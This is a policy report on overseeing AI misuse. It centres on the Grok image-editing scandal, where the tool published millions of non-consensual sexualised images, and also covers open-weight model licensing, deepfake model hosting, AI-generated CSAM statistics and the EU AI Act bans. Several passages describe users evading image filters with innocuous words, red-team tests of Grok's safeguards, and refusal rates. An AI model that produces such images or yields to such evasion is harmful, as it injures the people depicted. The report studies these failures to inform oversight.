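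### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A company can also alert someone close to the user, such as a parent. It can reasonably do so on weaker evidence than it would need to report the user to the police, because a call from a worried parent is less frightening than a police visit.

When a parent and teenager have linked accounts, OpenAI may in rare cases notify the parent if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in the teenager. The alert may arrive by email, text message, phone notification, or all three. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert contains only what they need to support the teenager's safety.

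In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon add a trusted contact feature for adults, which notifies a person the user has chosen when the user may need support. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, the feature raises fewer privacy objections than a report to the police, but it reaches only people who expect to need help and have someone they trust.

OpenAI designed both features mainly for users who may harm themselves, and they are less suited to threats against other people. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to name a contact who would try to stop it. If a parent is the cause of a teenager's distress, alerting that parent could make matters worse. Relatives may also be at risk, as they were in Tumbler Ridge, and an alert saying only that a family member is struggling would not warn them of the danger.

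## The Grok image-editing case of 2025 and 2026

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. xAI and its sister company X at first relied mainly on threats to punish users. By the time they restricted the tool, it had published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

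### How the editing spread

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok's image-editing feature developed. From about April 2025, users could tag Grok's public account, @Grok, under a post on X and ask it to change the post's picture. In July, xAI switched to a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. News reports such as Newswav's date the button to 29 December, but the commissioner had submissions from both companies.

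The button opened Grok's website, where the edited image stayed private unless the user shared it. A request to @Grok was riskier for the person in the photograph because the bot posted the edited image in the public thread.

Demand jumped after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

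The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". Some probably did, but many didn't need to disguise their requests. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that words such as "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common in the requests.

### The safeguards already in place

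xAI's rules already banned sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The company also told the commissioner that it had filters on requests and outputs, including classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child", and lists of hashes of known abuse images. Hash matching can't recognise a picture that Grok has just made. A search for the word "child" doesn't flag "put her in a bikini", even when the photograph shows a girl of ten. Catching that request takes a filter that examines the words and the photograph together, or one that checks the finished picture.

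xAI's privacy assessment had recognised that people might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation, but it rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low". One of its protections was a limit on how much people could do without logging in, so that abusers would need accounts that xAI could ban. That suits a small number of offenders, and the commissioner found that xAI had not considered large numbers of users making such images. Nor had it assessed @Grok separately, because it saw the account as just another way to reach existing features. This overlooked the harm that comes from publishing every result automatically.

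The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, citing anonymous sources, that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. X's safety staff had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, so a bigger team might have made little difference unless management had also listened to it.

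### Why punishing users did not stop it

On 3 January Musk announced that people who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like people who uploaded it. X, quoted by TechSpot, said that anyone using or prompting Grok in this way "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Those consequences included permanent suspension and X working with the police.

The threat of punishment covered only illegal content, and a picture of an adult in a bikini is legal in many places even if she never agreed to it. Punishment also comes too late for the victim. @Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, about 340 a minute, and no reviewer saw them first. The demand was also too widespread for X to stop by quickly banning a few people, since the 20,000 images Bouchaud collected came from 8,500 users.

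xAI's reports to the authorities were another weak point. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, cites NCMEC as finding that more than 90% of them were useless because they lacked key information. Police need enough information in a report to find the user.

xAI later took the same approach further. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. That month Michigan Public (2026) described a lawsuit against the company itself, which alleges that a man in Wyoming used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos of his stepdaughter. If he used one account, even a crude count of sexual edits per user should have revealed him long before the total reached 7,000.

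The companies said little publicly about their own part in the scandal. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reports that a user had prompted Grok to write its widely shared apology for sexualising two young girls. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to journalists who asked for comment. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", The Independent reported. Most of the published counts don't directly contradict him, because they include images of children in swimwear or underwear.

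### Three measurements

Three groups estimated how much of @Grok's output was sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, took a random sample from about 4.6 million images. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to describe each image and confirmed the main proportions on 100 of them.

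| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

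These results are closer than they look. Women accounted for 81% of Bouchaud's images of people in minimal attire, or about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. CCDH also counted men and children, and included sexual poses and people covered in fluid meant to look sexual. According to Newswav, CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost two million. Bouchaud gave no total because the collection was not exhaustive, and most of it predates the surge.

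The sampling error in CCDH's overall figure is only about 30,000 images either way. Mistakes by its classifier, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%. That score could mean 91% precision and 99% recall, which would put the true total at about 2.8 million, or 99% precision and 91% recall, which would put it at about 3.3 million.

The estimate for children rests on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and its published totals, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, imply about 4.62 million images overall:

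101 / 20,000 × 4,620,000 ≈ 23,300

A count of 101 in a random sample has a standard error of about √101, or 10, so the 95% range is roughly 81 to 121 images. Each sampled image represents 231 on X, so the 95% range for the total is about 19,000 to 28,000.

That range does not include classification error. People checked every image that the model had labelled as showing a child, which should have removed most false alarms. They would have missed children whom the model had labelled as adults, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire among 20,000, but used a narrower definition and an earlier period.

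None of the three studies could establish how many of the people shown had consented, or even how many were real. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging @Grok were to someone else's post. This suggests that consent was rare, but the figure includes questions and other requests unrelated to images. The studies also counted images instead of victims, and their totals leave out images people made privately on Grok's app and website.

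Removal was also slow. On 15 January, about a week after CCDH's sampling period ended, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children were still public. Virginia later cited this finding in a lawsuit described in *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026).

### The restrictions of January 2026

X began its crisis protocol on 28 December and started searching for violating posts. Its first technical restrictions allowed only paying subscribers to make image requests to @Grok. The companies date this change to 8 January, and most news reports date it to 9 January. It greatly reduced the number of images, but TechSpot found that free users could still edit pictures through X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in X's app. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*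 (2026).

A subscription makes an abuser easier to identify because it links the account to a payment, but the abuse remains possible. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which followed Bouchaud's report, objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to nearly all.

On 14 January X announced that nobody could use @Grok to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in the version of Grok built into X, but only in countries where they are illegal, such as the UK. This block doesn't stop a user in a country without such a law from making these images of a woman in London. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether two days earlier, though Indonesia later lifted its ban.

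These measures changed what @Grok published. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of that fall came before X's announcement, which supports the companies' statement to the commissioner that they had begun blocking sexualised edits by @Grok on 8 January. The number of such images must have fallen even more than the share, because @Grok was making far fewer images of any kind.

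X itself claimed less. In March it told the commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it didn't give the starting number. It may have used a different definition or period.

The new filter was also narrow. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A later test found that Grok still undressed men in images (Engadget, *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*).

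### Grok's own app and website

The companies told the commissioner that they had extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to Grok's separate app and website on 14 January. Tests of the chatbot suggest that it worked poorly. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexual or humiliating versions while claiming that the subjects had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries their results:

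| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The improvement may be due to chance, since a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. In 17 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok they would use the picture to degrade the person. These statements made the lack of consent clear, so a basic check of the request should have stopped the edit.

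ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. This is good evidence that xAI could have blocked these edits with existing methods. It doesn't show how the rivals would handle more deceptive prompts, or how many harmless edits they refuse.

The reporters didn't ask for nudity, but AI Forensics examined 2,000 other user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to involve minors. These conversations may not be typical of private use, but they show that Grok could produce full nudity on the website while X was restricting images of people in bikinis.

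In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported explicit images and videos on Grok.com and links to some Grok creations circulating on X. The material became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies. Monitoring was by then a clear weakness, because xAI stored the material on its own site and could have searched for it itself.

When the commissioner reported on 11 June, xAI said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. It had also stopped non-paying users from making pictures in the main image section of the Grok app and website, and was testing a filter that takes more account of context. The commissioner found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could. The companies refused, but promised quarterly reports with statistics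 on how well the safeguards performed.

In November, after Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's new parent company, SpaceX, the company again blamed users, saying they had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten those safeguards. But by the companies' own account, 11 days passed between the start of X's crisis protocol and the first technical restrictions, and many requests during that period asked for a bikini in plain words.

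## Models that anyone can download

Most of the oversight described so far depends on a company receiving the user's request. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company receives the request, so there is no account to ban and no user to report. The user can also turn off any filter that comes with the model, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The remaining controls are the model's licence and its training, which may still make it refuse some requests.

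Many people who use open-weight models don't run them at home, though. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A good home graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold one sixty-fifth of it. Most people would have to use such a model through a business with a data centre, which can choose to filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Image models are much smaller, and many run on an ordinary computer.

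### What the licences forbid

The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are a family of standard licences that let people copy and adapt a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, an international research group, released its language model BLOOM under one that forbids automated posting online, among other uses. Meta attached a similar policy to its Llama 2 model. By 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, used Meta's licence.

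The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, written for ordinary software, let people use a model for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft released Phi-2 under MIT. By the usual definition, an open-source licence can't restrict what people do with the software, so a model with a list of forbidden uses isn't open source, even if its maker calls it that.

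Several leading open-weight models of 2026 have permissive licences or restrict business use:

- **GLM 5.2**, another Chinese model, has an MIT licence, as Bochinski (2026), in *The Kimi K3 Moment*, notes.
- **Kimi K3** has a licence that requires cloud companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before they resell access, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 asked only that very large businesses display the model's name.
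- **MiniMax M2.7** forbids commercial use without written permission, BestHub reports.

None of these conditions is aimed at deepfakes or phishing. Kimi K3's condition could still help with oversight, because it gives Moonshot a contract with each large company that resells the model, and Moonshot could use that contract to require filters.

No developer appears to have sued to stop a harmful use of an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley knew of no such case by 2025, and the best-known licence disputes of 2026 have been about attribution. In March, for example, the coding company Cursor faced criticism for building a feature on Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, but Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* lists no lawsuit as of that month.

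Even if a developer sued, its licence might not bind the person who misused the model. Klyman cites an argument that people who pass on a RAIL-licensed model have no duty to enforce its restrictions against the next user, and that the developer can't sue that user either. He also found that open developers' policies named an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. One explanation he offers is that a ban has less downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individuals anyway.

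### Models made to depict real people

People still have to get models from somewhere, so the sites that host them have some control. The best-documented case is Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Many of its files are adapters, small additions that make a larger model, such as Stable Diffusion, draw a particular style or person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. A separate survey of 221,304 items on the site, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), found 33,804 flagged as depicting real people. When Hawkins and colleagues labelled about 2,000 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, 96% depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

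Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but they applied only to pictures on the site, so a user could upload a model capable of making sexual images of an actress as long as the sample pictures complied. Enforcement was also incomplete. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 public requests in which Civitai users offered payment for models or images. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, and 24 of those included example images that Civitai itself had rated as adult.

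The site did better at keeping out models made to depict children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for making CSAM and removing five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that a host can keep a category of models off its public pages if it looks for such models before anyone complains.

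### Pressure from payment companies

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people after payment companies put pressure on it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws. Civitai stopped taking card payments on 23 May because it had lost its processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

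Users had already begun saving the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort in which they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, even though its policy forbids content published without the consent of the people it shows. The uploads equalled about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Other creators moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which in July announced its own "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes these restrictions to payment companies too.

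The bans probably made the models harder to find and to earn money from. Their effect on the number of deepfakes is unknown, because people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it and sharing it privately. Stopping new models may be more practical. All the "Celebrity" models on Civitai came from about 2,800 users, one of whom had uploaded 975, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active creators.

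Pressure from payment companies can also lead to overly broad restrictions. Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general, including those that depict nobody real. A card company can force such a change without publishing a policy or hearing an appeal from the people who lose their work.

### Cloud providers, app stores and search engines

A cloud provider has more direct control when it runs the model itself. Civitai let people generate images on its site, and another company, OctoML, ran the models on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies introduced new measures after 404 Media's investigation. OctoML received every prompt, so it could filter open-weight models much as OpenAI filters its own.

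App stores can remove apps that "undress" people in photographs, and search engines can stop listing websites that do the same. These steps don't affect models saved on people's computers, but they can make abuse less convenient for people who wouldn't install one. Advertisements can also lead these people to abusive services. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, learned that people had clicked on advertisements on mainstream social media and reached chatbot sites offering such images.

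### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts monitor forums where offenders discuss their methods. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) concludes that open models "remain the tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse material, because they run offline and nobody moderates them. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The model files are small and easy to copy, so removing one from a website does little to stop it circulating.

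Offenders on some of these forums warn each other not to use hosted models such as Grok Imagine, because the company might keep records and trace them. Some forums ban members who try. This is good evidence that monitoring deters people, but it also shows that some of them switch to downloadable models. These communities care unusually strongly about anonymity, so less careful offenders may behave differently.

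The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that new open-source video models may have contributed to the rise, and that offenders may have switched from still images to video. Its totals support the second idea, since they imply that still images fell by about a third that year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that still images then rose again, with the IWF counting 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

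These counts measure what the IWF found, which depends partly on where its analysts looked and what the public reported. They also cover material from every kind of generator, so they can't show how much of the growth came from open-weight models.

### The arguments over open release

Open weights let researchers study a model's internal computations directly and test its safeguards without risking a ban. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from those policies, so a person who attacks a hosted model to report its faults risks losing their account.

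Running a model locally also protects privacy, since prompts don't have to leave the user's computer, and makes people less dependent on one company. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for every customer in June 2026 after a government order. If customers had been running downloaded copies, nobody could have switched those off. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster licenses the models so that the recordings stay with the communities that provided them.

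Competition is another argument for releasing the weights, and it may be the main one for developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it spreads further than Moonshot could take it alone. Customers benefit too. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price.

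The research benefit has limits, because "open" often means only that people can download the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders therefore can't fully check what a model was trained on, including whether the data contained abusive images.

The case against release is that a developer can't take a model back if it turns out to be dangerous. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser. The model did so by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The developer of a hosted model could have added a filter the same day, but because GLM 5.3 is open-weight, Firefox's developers have to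 deliver their fixes faster instead.

Supporters and opponents of open release often have different models in mind. A speech model for te reo Māori is of little use to a hacker, and worries about GLM 5.3 are not a reason to keep the speech model closed. Release decisions are hardest for the most capable general models, which are useful to both defenders and attackers.

### How far behind open models are

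Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He compared their scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

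| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the best from an American company, was 177 days behind. Across these releases, the gap has not narrowed steadily since 2024.

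Other estimates of the gap differ somewhat. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so open models may be further behind than their public scores suggest. Raschka also notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

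A filter on a hosted model may therefore restrict a new and dangerous ability for only a few months before people can get similar help from a model without one. That delay can still help a lot, but only if defenders use it. The organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos found their 129,000 software vulnerabilities in about that much time. The delay may be longer for people who can't afford powerful hardware. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leading model.

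The delay can also be shorter than the gap in general ability. Bochinski cites tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM 5.2 beat Claude at cybersecurity work, and attributes the result to Claude's refusals. The open model was already more useful to an ordinary customer doing that work. He concludes that restrictions on American models constrain only American companies' customers. That is too strong, because those customers include many of the people who might misuse a model, and some of them won't bother to switch.

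Open models can already make realistic sexual images of real people, so filters on hosted image generators do almost nothing to delay the spread of that ability. The filters are useful because they keep the ability out of products that millions of people already use. Civitai's "Celebrity" models took about two years to reach 15 million downloads, though each download could produce any number of pictures. But @Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, many of them sexualised, and users only had to type a reply to get one.

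## Laws that require safeguards

When Grok began undressing people in photographs, no EU law explicitly required image generators to prevent this, but one has since 2 December 2026. Other laws in Europe and the United States require companies to mark AI content, take down intimate images, assess risks or report serious incidents.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
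|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on sexual deepfake systems (since 2 December 2026) | Suppliers and business users of AI systems | Keep systems that make this material, or lack adequate safeguards against it, off the market | AI Office, national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: marking (since 2 August 2026) | Suppliers of generators | Put machine-readable marks on output | AI Office, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
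| EU AI Act: advanced models (enforced since 2 August 2026) | Developers of the most advanced general models | Reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 6% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search engines and services where users share content | Assess and reduce illegal content | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
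| US Take It Down Act (removal duty since 19 May 2026) | Sites and apps that host users' content | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission | More than $50,000 per violation |
| California SB 243 (since 1 January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Respond to signs of suicide risk, protect minors | Injured users, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
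| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation |

### What the EU ban covers

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans. The first, Article 5(1)(ba), forbids companies to supply or use systems that create or alter certain sexual material without consent. It covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and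 the person must give it for the generation itself, so agreeing to pose for a photograph is not enough.

The regulation's preamble defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. It defines a depiction as realistic if the face, voice or body is credible, even if the setting is absurd, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count. The definition excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies.

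This definition leaves out much of what caused the Grok scandal. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if their intimate parts stay hidden, so the ban doesn't cover most pictures of women in bikinis. It also wouldn't cover the altered photograph of the colleague in her underwear, although she might still have a claim under national privacy or image rights. The ban would cover the full nudity that AI Forensics found on Grok's website.

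Lawmakers argued that the ban is a justified limit on free expression partly because it is narrow. They also wanted to allow apps that let shoppers try on clothes. A ban on any revealing picture would have legally required the over-blocking that fashion businesses already complain about.

The second addition, Article 5(1)(bb), covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. It uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which concerns sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for mainly sexual purposes, so many pictures of children in swimwear would fall outside this ban too. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can protect police investigators and people who test a model's safeguards. A developer may therefore have to check each country's rules before testing whether its own model can make such images.

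INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting abuse material, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that neither ban removes pictures already online. It adds that the EU has reinstated, until 3 April 2028, temporary rules that let online services voluntarily look for CSAM. Negotiations on a permanent law continue.

### When a general model falls under the ban

A "nudify" app falls under the ban because making these pictures is its purpose. ChatGPT and Grok have other purposes, so lawmakers wrote a separate test for systems like them. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision, Article 5(1a). A supplier breaks the law if all of these are true:

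- The system's design or abilities make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get that result without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the result and correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

A prompt that undresses people every time would meet the first condition, but a single chance result probably would not. The third condition makes a company's response to reports part of the test, so a supplier with good filters could still break the law by ignoring evidence that users have found a way past them. If a general system fails the test, the ban applies to the part that generates the forbidden material, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026).

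The rule is more lenient for businesses that use someone else's system. They break it only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. A clothing shop that uses a badly protected image model for its catalogue does not break the rule, even if the model once produces a nude by accident. The AI Act's definition of a business user excludes purely personal activity, so a man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph for his own amusement is mainly a matter for criminal law.

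Open-weight models were harder to fit into the regulation. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, warned that making open developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The regulation partly addresses this concern by making anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model responsible for the altered version as if it were a new system. Under the preamble, which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the developer releases the model.

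It remains unclear whether an easy change, such as switching off Stable Diffusion's safety checker, counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer can rely on the checker as a safeguard. Otherwise, a removable filter gives the developer very little protection, and the developer would have to build safeguards into the model's training.

### The dispute over reasonable safeguards

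The preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The list includes measures built into the model and measures added later, and doesn't require any particular one. But the article calls for technical measures, so a usage policy forbidding nude deepfakes could hardly be enough on its own. A company that hosts its model may also have to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

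Safeguards are adequate under the preamble if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. This wording is less strict than "reliably", the word used in the article itself. The difference matters because no filter is perfect. Köver cites the blocks at OpenAI and Google as examples of existing safeguards and notes that users can get around them.

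OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to judge whether safeguards are adequate. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts would have given the user a forbidden picture. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them has about a 39% chance of at least one success. A regulator could reasonably call this system adequate because it stops nearly every attempt, or inadequate because a persistent user can eventually get a forbidden picture. The tests also covered sexual content in general, not only pictures of real people, so they don't directly measure what the law forbids.

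Comparing a system with its competitors may settle the easier cases. In January, Grok complied with most of the Reuters reporters' requests for sexualised edits, while three rival models refused them all. xAI would have struggled to describe Grok's safeguards then as state of the art. The standard also rises as filters improve, without any change to the law. This is useful against large companies that fall behind, but a small supplier may be unable to afford the safeguards OpenAI runs. The preamble gives small suppliers some protection by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system.

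Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want a broader law than AlgorithmWatch does. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight were shown in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify app next to a politician's portrait or biography. These pages generate nothing themselves, so the ban may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues recommend extending it to gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models.

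On the day both bans took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, but companies already have to comply. Even the final guidelines will be only the Commission's interpretation, since the EU's courts have final authority over what the law means.

### Who enforces the ban

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large platforms. ChatGPT and Grok should therefore both fall under its supervision. A national authority supervises a nudify app that a small company has built on someone else's model.

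The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. Belgium's telecoms regulator will probably take on the role, but the Belgian parliament has not yet passed the necessary law or set a date for a vote. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has had the job since the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act.

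Individuals and organisations can file complaints about violations or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Usage policies usually don't give victims these options.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €700 million. A nudify business with €2 million in turnover could pay at most €140,000, which may be less than it earns from the app in a few months. The order to leave the market matters more to such a business than the fine, if an authority can find the business. Shultz and colleagues note that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them offshore.

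On the day the ban began, the Commission therefore also asked companies that lead users to nudify apps (Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta) what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. These were requests for information under another law, the Digital Services Act, not penalties under the ban.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said that victims had previously been left to seek a remedy after the event. "Now we are stopping it at source", he said (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This fairly describes what the ban can do to a hosted generator whose owner does business in Europe, but it is too optimistic about models that people have already downloaded.

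### The Digital Services Act and X's reports

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for "systemic" risks in their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and gender-based violence. Platforms must then take measures to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

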